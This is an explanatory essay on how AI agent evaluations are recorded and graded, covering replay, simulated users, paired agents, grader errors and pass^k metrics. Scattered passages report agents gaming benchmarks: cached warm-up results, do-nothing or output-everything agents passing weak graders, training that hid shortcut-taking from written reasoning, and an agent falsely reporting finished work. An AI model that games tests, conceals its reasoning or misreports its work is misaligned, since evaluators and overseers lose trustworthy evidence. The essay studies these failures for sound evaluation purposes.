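The specification is easy to overlook because it is not part of what the agent did. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that used the same inputs for a warm-up and for the timed run. The agent's program saved its warm-up results, so the timed run measured the time taken to look them up, about 0.009 milliseconds. Saving results for later use is normal programming, so an auditor would see the problem only by knowing how the warm-up related to the timed run.

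A partial record can more easily show that something happened than that it didn't. A fragment of a log can prove that a coding agent deleted a database, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a few confirmed incidents may be all a safety analysis needs. Showing that the agent never deleted one requires a log with no relevant gaps and a search that would have found a deletion.

How an audit records uncertainty therefore matters. When the evidence is incomplete, HackDetect's judge answers "no" or "partial" and names the missing link. Each record is clear on its own, but a table of totals doesn't show whether a "no" came from a clean run or an incomplete log, so a benchmark that stores little could appear cleaner than one that stores everything. Shao and colleagues partly address this by requiring lower confidence when tool output is cut short, the submitted code is missing, or the log lists changed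 files without the changes themselves.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and classifies each as a real failure by the agent, a mistake by the grader, a broken task, or a case of insufficient evidence. The audit allowed for insufficient evidence even though the sampled runs included reasoning, actions and screenshots for individual steps. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend treating missing fields as gaps in the evidence and not filling them by inference.

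### Three things people call replay

Evaluators often say that a good record should be "replayable". They may mean that someone can retrace a judgment, run the grader again or repeat the agent's actions, and each of these requires different information.

Retracing a judgment requires the least recorded information. The bundle described by Shao and colleagues records each tool call's command, the files or web addresses it touched, a timestamp where available and a pointer to the raw log. It stores a content hash for each submitted file, a short code computed from the contents that can be used to detect later changes. It also includes the judge's prompt, the model settings and the lines the judge read. Another person can then follow every step from the evidence to the verdict without running the agent again.

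Rerunning the grader also requires the right version of the grader and an accurate copy of the environment. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports that rescoring stored τ²-bench trajectories changed airline scores by between −7 and +2.5 points and lowered telecom scores by as much as 82 points. The trajectories were unchanged, but the second scoring applied new criteria or rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Telecom repairs depend partly on the customer's actions, so leaving those actions out of the rebuilt environment can cause a successful run to be scored as a failure.

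Repeating the agent's actions demands the most from a record, because it requires the state in which the run began. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover that state from logs of real work with coding agents. Such logs contain what the tools returned but no complete copy of the user's files or software. Shi and colleagues therefore used agents to restore files that appeared in the log, fill gaps by inference or from public sources, and work out which software had been installed at the start.

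To check the reconstruction, they ran the original tool calls in order and compared each new result with the recorded one. A language model scored each comparison between 0 and 1, and the replay score is the mean over all scored calls. Low-scoring calls pointed to missing files or software, which the agents tried to repair before running the calls again. The mean replay score was 0.9175, and the workspace acceptance rate was 82.6%.

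These are good results for incomplete logs, but a mean can hide a serious fault. If 39 of 40 calls match perfectly and the one that opens the main data file fails completely, the replay score is still 0.975. Replaying old calls also tests only the parts of the environment that the original agent used. Another agent might open a file that the first one ignored, and the replay can't show whether that file is correct. Saving a copy of the environment before the run would avoid most of this work.

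### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and logs often include it. Kirgis and colleagues consider this reasoning especially valuable because it often reveals intentions before any action does. A model that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gives the same final answer as one that never considered deception, so only the reasoning could show the difference.

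A model does not have to write down what it is doing, and training can make it less likely to. Google analysed a training run in which the training process had access to a model's written reasoning and so could influence it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

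During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone who counted only the words would have concluded that shortcuts were declining. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

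Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that training on the reasoning caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so the size of the effect may well differ in other models. Even at the start, the reasoning omitted about one shortcut in nine.

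Reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence when it reveals something than when it does not. If an agent writes that it will copy the answer file and then opens it, the two records support each other. If it opens the file without mentioning it, the omission does not show that it left the answers unused. The weight given to an omission may also depend on the model, because some models are better than others at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

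An evaluator can test how much a verdict depends on the agent's own account by withholding that account from the judge. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compares language-model judges that see the agent's reasoning and code, the recorded state of the environment, or both. The software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the judge following instructions. When the agent's account gives little detail, the judge is instructed to look at the recorded evidence and infer nothing from what the account leaves out.

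## Simulated users and other agents as part of the test

Part of the log of an interactive test comes from a simulated user or another agent that is not being tested. If the simulated user, Mia Li, had stated her 11 o'clock limit in her first message, the agent's task would have been easier, but the program would have scored the booking the same way.

An evaluator can give every agent the same simulated customer with the same instruction, but cannot fix the customer's replies, because they depend on what each agent says. The agent being tested therefore influences part of the instrument used to measure it.

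An agent's success rate can depend on which model plays the user. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the user model, on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. Across seven user models, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. On the 50 airline tasks it ranged from 64% to 92%, although each agent-user combination had only one run per task, so chance explains some of the spread.

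In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, keeping GPT-5.4 as the simulated user and varying the agent. Another language model judged whether the user behaved coherently, which it did more often with more successful agents (r = 0.81 across 18 sets of runs). Ma and colleagues attribute this to the agents, since one that ignores questions or repeats itself can make the user behave incoherently. Leaving out the runs with incoherent users did not change the ranking of the agents.

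### How evaluators build a simulated user

In the τ-bench family, the simulated user's private instruction specifies its persona, its goal, and what it knows and does not know. General rules require it to wait for the agent to ask before providing information, to invent nothing, and to continue until it reaches the goal. At each turn, it reads the instruction and the conversation so far, then writes the next message or ends the conversation.

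Another approach starts from a real person's session with an agent. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use the conversation, the uploaded files and the finished work to build a profile of what the person wanted, their constraints, how they wrote and what would make them stop. The simulation opens with the person's real first message. After that, the simulated user has to judge the agent's work by the real person's standards rather than follow the old transcript, because a different agent may produce different work.

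Developers can also train a model to write like customers. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 87,677 support chats from a telecommunications company. In blind comparisons, volunteers found the best small model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones and GPT-4o-mini's the least realistic. But when GPT-4o-mini acted as a judge, it rated the customers in its own conversations as more coherent than real customers. A classifier could still tell the best small model's conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time, so conversations that look plausible one by one may differ from real ones as a group.

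### How simulated users fail

Jain and Sandhu score the simulated user separately from the agent. For each task, a language model turns the user's instruction and general rules into about six pass-or-fail criteria. The fidelity score is the share of runs in which the simulated user meets every criterion. The user failed at least one criterion in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs.

The most common fault was premature disclosure. One telecom customer, for instance, opened the conversation with a name and phone number that the agent had not yet asked for. Premature disclosure changed the agent's success rate by only about four percentage points on average. But in successful runs, which all receive the same score, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user disclosed information too early.

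Other faults changed the result more visibly. When users abandoned the goal, stopped early or accepted an outcome that their instructions ruled out, the agent's success rate fell by about 52 points. But a high success rate doesn't guarantee that the user behaved properly. The agent succeeded on 94.7% of telecom tasks with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but the two customers' fidelity scores were 47.4% and 73.7%, respectively.

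These fidelity scores also contain errors, because the same model wrote and applied the criteria, and one person audited a small sample. A separate program found 54 telecom runs in which the simulated user skipped a required action, but the model had passed the user on every criterion in 23 of them.

A simulated user can also approve work that a real user would reject. In one of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' examples, the user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the logo and banner as image files, while another delivered only prompts for creating them elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages "perfect", so the agents would appear equally good if the evaluator used this feedback as a score.

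### Comparisons with real people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared the simulated customer with human participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each level of difficulty from no successes to five. Each participant played the customer in four tasks with the same GPT-4o agent, and the benchmark's usual program scored the results.

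The choice of model to simulate the customer affected the agent's success rate even before any people took part. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure had a standard deviation of about three percentage points over three runs.

With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded on 45.2% of the selected tasks. To compare people with the simulation, Seshadri and colleagues used a weighted average of the gaps at each level of difficulty:

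ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated users at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The result was 15.1 percentage points. Tasks on which the agent had always failed with the simulated customer had a 30.8% success rate with people. Tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation had only 39.0% with people.

Selection may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks, because the same five runs seem to be used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent that normally solves a task one time in five will fail five times in a row about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so some tasks in the lowest group may have been easier than those runs suggested. A new set of simulated runs would show how much of the gap remains.

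The differences between groups of people do not have this problem. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The average gap from the simulation was also larger for AAVE speakers, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, although the AAVE figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

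Seshadri and colleagues also compared the causes of failure in 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with real people, who more often misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. Some of these mistakes may come from having to follow someone else's written instructions, which real customers do not do.

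Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared more simulators on a wider set of tasks. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three human conversations per task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

Their similarity index, which runs from 0 to 100, averages six measures: communication style, how much information users reveal, how they clarify, how they react to errors, how closely the agent's success rates match, and how closely ratings of the conversations match. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. A model's general ability predicted its score poorly.

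The simulators were mostly more cooperative than people. GPT-4o used polite language in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

GPT-5.1 also gave the agent higher ratings than participants did, by about 55% of the length of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for the overall score. But it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded, so its leniency concerned the experience more than the result.

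A simulator can lower the agent's score without being more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models trained on real users' messages exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had not revealed. But in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, four specialised models produced success rates below the human figure and had low similarity scores, probably because they were bad at following complicated instructions.

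Both studies are limited because each used one agent and had participants play a role in English. Their success rates do not contradict each other, since the agents and task selections differed. Even so, the two studies together make it hard to defend treating a score with a simulated customer as a success rate with real customers.

### Checking the simulator

Developers can test a simulator before relying on it, but these tests also need checking. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users and tried to detect them with four existing sets of simulator metrics. The faults included approving broken work, changing the goal and favouring one agent. The best two sets detected six faults, and none of the four detected favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

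Their own set of metrics detected all ten. But the same team designed both the faults and the metrics, and counted a fault as detected if any one metric fell reliably, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Detecting a drop on average is also easier than picking out individual bad runs. At a threshold that let through 5% of the faulty simulations, their best metric for individual runs kept only 10% of the sound ones.

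They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions and found that none was best at everything. The simulator with the most faithful behaviour overall was not the best at ranking agents. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The simulator that ranked agents best reached 0.67. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so this score corresponds to 30 pairs in the order given by real users' reactions and six reversed.

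### Other agents as counterparts

When the counterpart is another AI agent, both sides may be under test. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents in social situations by giving two of them a shared scenario and private goals. In one scenario, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. Each agent also plays a character with a secret. Family members, friends and partners can see everything in each other's profiles except the secret, while strangers see nothing.

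The log records speech, gestures and actions over at most 20 turns. A judge then scores each agent separately on seven dimensions, including whether it reached its goal, kept its secret, followed social rules and preserved the relationship. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) describes the overall score as the average of the seven. Goal completion runs from 0 to 10 and secrecy from −10 to 0. An agent that fully reaches its goal but completely gives away its secret can therefore have the same average as one that keeps the secret and achieves nothing, so the separate scores are needed to tell them apart.

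*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) jointly scores two coding agents, each assigned a different feature to add to the same software. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can exchange messages. A program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all of them.

Each of the 652 tasks has a control in which one agent builds both features alone. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, models from 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent, which suggests that coordination was a large part of the pairs' difficulty. Messages between the agents reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly increase success.

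A joint score does not show which agent caused a failure, so a reviewer has to compare the agents' messages with the code. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the promise and could not inspect the work. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures and attributed 32% to broken or unverifiable commitments, 42% to agents that did not account for what their partner had told them, and 26% to poor communication.

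An agent's score with one partner may not carry over to another, because the best action depends on what the partner does. A seller can ask for more after a generous offer but may need to argue or walk away after a very low one. A high score against a negotiator who concedes easily is therefore weak evidence of skill against a firm one. Scores on cooperative tasks may not carry over either, since two copies of one model may share habits that a different model lacks.

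Zhou, Zhu and colleagues ran every pairing of their four models and found that the partner strongly influenced how agents behaved. In CooperBench, six compatible features form 15 pairs, which give 15 tasks when a model works with a copy of itself but 30 when two different models work together, because either model can take either feature. Reporting each pairing separately would show whether an agent works well with many partners or only with one.

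### What simulation can show on its own

Simulation is attractive because it is cheap and saves participants' time. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, a simulated user cost between 0.6 and 18 cents per conversation, and the most expensive was not the most faithful. Gemma-31B met all its criteria in 84.5% of runs at under two cents each, so 375 conversations would cost about $7, excluding the cost of the agent. Seshadri and colleagues allowed people 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, 375 conversations would take 55 to 62 hours of participants' time.

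Simulation also makes a test easier to repeat under similar conditions, at least while the simulating model is available. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but it had been withdrawn in October 2025.

| Claim | Is simulation enough? |
|---|---|
| The agent can make a particular mistake | Yes, if the log shows that the simulated user did not cause it by breaking its instructions |
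| A new version of an agent does better with this simulated user | Yes, with the same simulator and enough runs |
| Two particular models can complete a task together | Yes, but only for that pairing and protocol |
| One agent will serve real customers better than another | No, people need to confirm the ranking |
| An agent serves different groups of people equally well | No, the test needs participants from those groups |

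Using several simulators can show whether a result depends on one model, but the simulators may all be too polite. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the evaluator should not use the simulated ranking to predict which agent will work better for people.

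### Effects on people over repeated use

Some claims are about changes in the user. Suppose someone talks to a companion chatbot every evening for three months and gradually stops seeing friends. Every reply might pass a test for harmful content, and the chatbot might complete every request. To find out whether the chatbot contributed to the change, a researcher has to measure the person's relationships, mood and dependence over time, and compare them with those of similar people who did not use it or used a different version.

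A simulated user cannot provide evidence of what an agent does to people. It can produce statements about feeling lonely, but it has no friendships outside the conversation to lose. Even long simulations usually measure how agents perform over time. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), for example, runs repeated social episodes and finds that agents with a simple memory become worse at reaching their goals, while people remain consistent.

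Real chat logs cover many more people than an experiment can, but they leave cause and effect unclear. Lonely people may use a companion chatbot more, so heavy use and loneliness can occur together even if the chatbot does no harm. Randomly assigning volunteers to different versions of the chatbot would help to show whether it contributes to loneliness. Once such a study has linked a particular behaviour to harm, evaluators can use simulated conversations to look for that behaviour in new models.

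Researchers cannot ethically expose people to serious harm just to measure it, and studies with children need particular care. Simulated users are useful for exploring such cases, but the results support claims only about the chatbot's behaviour. For example, a conversation with a simulated child could show that a chatbot encourages children to keep secrets from their parents, but not how many real children would follow that advice.

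## Scoring the final result

When a run ends, a grader decides whether the agent completed the task. Most benchmarks grade only the result, such as an answer, a changed database or a piece of code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *outcome validity* for the basic requirement that the grader report success when, and only when, the agent completed the task. Task validity is a separate requirement that the task can be completed only with the capability being tested.

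In 2025, Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used benchmarks with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, and the flaws depended largely on the kind of grader.

### Matching text

The simplest grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. If the whole text must match, "1 hour 3 minutes" fails when the stored answer is "63 minutes", unless the benchmark's makers listed both. Substring matching passes any answer that contains the stored text, so it would pass "the fare is not $255" when the stored answer is "$255". An agent can also exploit it by listing every possible answer.

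τ-bench checks whether the agent's messages contain required text, which is sometimes as short as "4". Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that outputs all the data, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. Most of those passes came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, so weak text matching accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the airline score and 3.6 of the shop score.

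Text matching can also fail correct work. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrects a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines. The original script failed correct tables when the table and the answer key recorded true/false values differently, one as words and the other as 1 and 0, or when rounding made decimals differ slightly. Both faults were easy to fix. But for 30 columns with suspect answer keys, pairs of human experts agreed on the right interpretation only 57.8% of the time on average. *ELT-Bench-Verified* removed those columns because there was no reliable answer to replace the suspect ones.

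In WebArena, text matching and an unreliable language-model judge together inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and repaired the benchmark. In the repaired version, agents return their answers in a fixed structure, and the grader compares each value according to its type. For tasks that change a website, the grader also checks the site's underlying data.

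### Comparing final states

A state grader compares the environment at the end of a run with a reference. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes the grader for the banking tasks of the τ-bench family, which carries out the reference actions on a fresh copy of the database and then compares that copy with the agent's database field by field. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the success criteria under this method as unambiguous. The comparison gives the same result every time, but that result can be wrong if the reference is wrong or the task has more than one right outcome.

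*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports both problems in τ-bench. In one airline task, the answer key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allowed a certificate only after the customer changed or cancelled the reservation, which this customer did not want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In another task, the customer could have travelled with no bags or with three free ones, but the key accepted only a booking with none. Yao and colleagues had reworded τ-bench's instructions so that each task would have only one right outcome, but Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions too vague.

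According to Cuadron and colleagues, these errors limited airline scores to roughly 70%. On their corrected tasks, GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1%, and Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 went from last of the three to first. Some of the improvement may come from clearer customer instructions rather than better answer keys. The original scores were also close enough that chance could have affected their order.

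Kirgis and colleagues later reviewed the same airline tasks and found problems in 25 of the 50. Nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks puts the number of tasks with problems at 24.

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the flawed tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only about 1.6% on the excluded half, as one would expect if most of those tasks were impossible to pass. However, Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to find graders that were too strict than too lenient.

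The best-known result of the 2025 audit is that an agent that does nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% of an agent using GPT-4o. In 38% of these tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a ticket that does not allow one. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so the lenient grader passes it. In the shop domain, the same agent scored 6%. The result does not mean that every airline score was 38 points too high, because a competent agent may refuse these requests for the right reason.

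Sierra drew heavily on outside audits when it corrected the older tasks for *𝜏³-Bench*, but an agent can still pass some tasks by doing nothing. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks on runs whose correctness was known in advance. From each task's reference solution, it derived a run that does nothing, near-misses that skip one step or slightly change one value, and equivalent solutions that add something harmless, such as an extra search.

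The grader scored every run correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others it rejected the empty run but caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. The remaining 24 were airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged, and on 23 of them the empty run received full marks. Correcting an answer key can create such a task. Once Cuadron and colleagues removed the improper $150 certificate, the right outcome was an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing also produces. A grader could avoid this by also requiring the agent to look up the reservation and explain the refusal.

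Reference states can also go out of date. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to these sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, often because the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed. They estimated that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. Thirteen tasks are 28% of 46, so the loss could be that large only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13.

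XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, released a version in July 2025 that fixed more than 300 issues, including changed websites and fragile graders. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the maintainers have changed another 10% of the task instructions since then. A higher score in 2026 may therefore reflect easier or clearer tasks as well as a better agent.

The lab has also released a separate, harder test. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Graders check many weighted points in each task, and the leaderboard reports both the share of tasks with every point correct and the average share of points earned. An agent that meets nine of ten equally weighted points in every task would score 0% on the first measure and 90% on the second.

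A grader may also check for a sign of success instead of success itself. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One attack makes a database pause when a guess is correct, so the attacker can read the answer from the delay. The grader checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so agents could pass without causing a pause. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5 points, and corrected it.

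### Running tests on code

For programming tasks, the grader usually runs the agent's code. A unit test gives one part of a program a chosen input and checks the output. In SWE-bench, the tests come from the software project, where a programmer wrote them to check one particular repair, not every repair an agent might attempt.

One task concerns a Python library that fits curves to pairs of x and y values and failed when some values were missing. The correct fix is to drop any pair with a missing value. An agent's patch instead removed missing values from the x and y lists separately, then reported an error if the lists had different lengths. The patch passed because the only relevant test used data in which x and y were missing from the same rows. If an x were missing from one row and a y from another, the lists would have equal lengths, and the patch would pair some x values with the wrong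 y values without reporting an error.

Zhang and colleagues describe how hard it has been to remove such flaws. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed, but a later audit found 26 whose tests still accepted wrong patches.

Newer benchmarks have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues considered DeepSWE's graders the strongest they examined. Yet when they removed one block of changes at a time from each correct patch, at least one of the incomplete patches still received full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. They also confirmed grading errors in 27 of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam. One grader there compares five totals from a table of transactions but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if the agent assigns all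 of them to "unknown customer".

An altered solution can still be correct, however. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. Zhang and colleagues checked those 44 by hand and found that 34 still met every requirement. The other ten, spread over six tasks, should have failed.

Tests can also fail agents because the software around a task has changed. In May 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark, some of which had been affected by such changes or by unsuitable computing resources. Agents then solved several tasks that none had solved before, leaving none unsolved.

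Fuzz testing runs the agent's program and a reference program on random inputs, rather than hand-picked ones, and compares their outputs. KernelBench uses it to test kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Its random inputs varied the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so it missed kernels that fail when the shape or layout changes.

Random inputs may also be a poor test of a particular function. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu(x − 2), which equals x − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If every random x lies between 0 and 1, the right answer is always 0, so a kernel that returns 0 without calculating anything will pass.

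To measure KernelBench's error, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests for those flaws. They checked the tests by hand, ran them on one published collection of kernels, and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. The error could be larger or smaller for kernels from another model.

### A language model as the judge

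When answers vary too much for text matching, evaluators often ask a language model whether the answer is right. The judge receives the task, the agent's answer and usually a reference answer or a list of required facts. It can recognise a correct answer despite unexpected wording, but it can also miss an obvious error.

One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive takes 8, which adds up to 53, and the judge accepted it. The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks whose reference answer was "N/A".

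Zhang and colleagues tested a judge more systematically on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark in which 500 tasks share one model judge. When they gave the judge the required facts word for word, it marked all of them as present on 475 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. When they submitted the same input twice, with the randomness setting at zero, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks.

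The judge's instructions allow numbers to differ from the reference by up to 5%, but the judge failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40. An ordinary program would make this comparison without error, so it makes sense to use the model only for the parts of an answer that need interpretation. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing a judge's accuracy, consistency, and resistance to answers written to manipulate it before relying on it.

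### How grading errors change a score

A simple formula shows how errors in both directions combine. Let s be the agent's true success rate, m the share of successful runs that the grader fails, and f the share of failed runs that it passes. Then

observed score = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f.

Suppose a grader fails 10% of successful runs (m = 0.10) and passes 5% of failed ones (f = 0.05). An agent with a true success rate of 0.40 scores 0.39, with 0.36 from successful runs and 0.03 from failed ones, so the errors almost cancel. An agent with a true rate of 0.05 scores 0.0925, with 0.045 from successful runs and 0.0475 from failed ones. Its score is nearly twice its true rate, and more than half of its passes are false.

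If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed runs (f = 0.05) and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones (m = 0.10), scores are too high when the true success rate is below f/(m + f), or one third, and too low when it is above. False passes therefore matter most on hard tests, where agents rarely succeed. Wrongly failed runs matter more on easy tests, where an agent with a true rate of 0.95 would score only about 0.86. Grading errors also shrink the differences between agents, so a true difference of 10 points becomes 8.5.

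An evaluator who knows m and f can work backwards:

s = (observed score − f) / (1 − m − f).

To estimate m and f, an evaluator needs runs independently known to be correct or incorrect, such as the reference solutions and near-misses that Zhang and colleagues used. Rechecking a sample of passed runs instead estimates the share of passes that are false. In the example with a true rate of 0.05, that share is 51%, while f is 5%.

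Confusing these two kinds of error rate can reverse the direction of a correction. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries. In a checked sample of its answer keys, 11.65% were wrong. They treat this as the chance that any verdict is wrong, which lowers the top score from 74.9% to about 69.1%. If instead 11.65% of right answers fail and 11.65% of wrong answers pass, the same score implies a true rate of about 82.5%. A wrong key seems more likely to fail a right answer than to pass a wrong one, which favours an upward correction, unless models tend to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys.

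The formula also shows how an overly strict grader can lower an agent's score. Zhang and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes the graders, and tried it on the Terminal-Bench tasks. These graders rejected 97% of runs that did nothing but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so even a perfect agent might have scored about 45%.

The correction works best when m and f are the same for every agent. They differ between agents in the airline tasks because the false passes are concentrated in tasks where the right outcome is no change. An agent that does nothing gets all of these false passes, while an agent that wrongly grants refunds gets few. Fixing or removing those tasks is safer than adjusting every agent's score by the same formula.

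### One success in several attempts, or success every time

A single score can also hide how success is spread over repeated attempts. Two metrics that show this are pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one does. If c of n runs of a task succeed, the estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k), and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c,k)/C(n,k).

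Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs. For k = 1, the estimate of pass^k is 0.8. For k = 3, there are ten possible groups of three runs and four of them avoid the failure, so the estimate is 0.4. For k = 5, the only group includes the failure, so the estimate is 0. Pass@3 is 1 because every group of three contains a success.

An agent that scores 0 at k = 5 may still be able to succeed five times in a row. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would do so about 33% of the time. When each task is run exactly k times (n = k), it contributes either 0 or 1, so the result is reliable only as an average over many tasks. Running each task more than k times gives a steadier estimate.

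Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on these measures:

| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Solves every task half the time | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Real agents usually fall between succeeding equally often on every task and always solving the same tasks. The original τ-bench repository lists an airline score of 0.460 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and a pass^4 (the chance of solving a task on all four attempts) of 0.225. Its pass^4 would have been about 0.04 if it had solved every task 46% of the time, and 0.46 if it had always solved the same 46% of tasks and failed the rest.

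Average success estimates how many tasks an agent will complete when it gets one attempt at each. Pass@k estimates how likely the agent is to solve a task within k attempts. That is useful when someone can recognise a successful attempt, as a programmer with thorough tests can. It is also relevant to misuse, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Pass^k measures how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. This matters because Mia Li cannot discard four wrong bookings and keep the fifth, and an airline wants the same request to have the same result whenever a customer makes it. But pass^5 is not the chance of serving five different customers correctly in a row, which is about 3% for both agents in the table if each customer brings a randomly chosen task.

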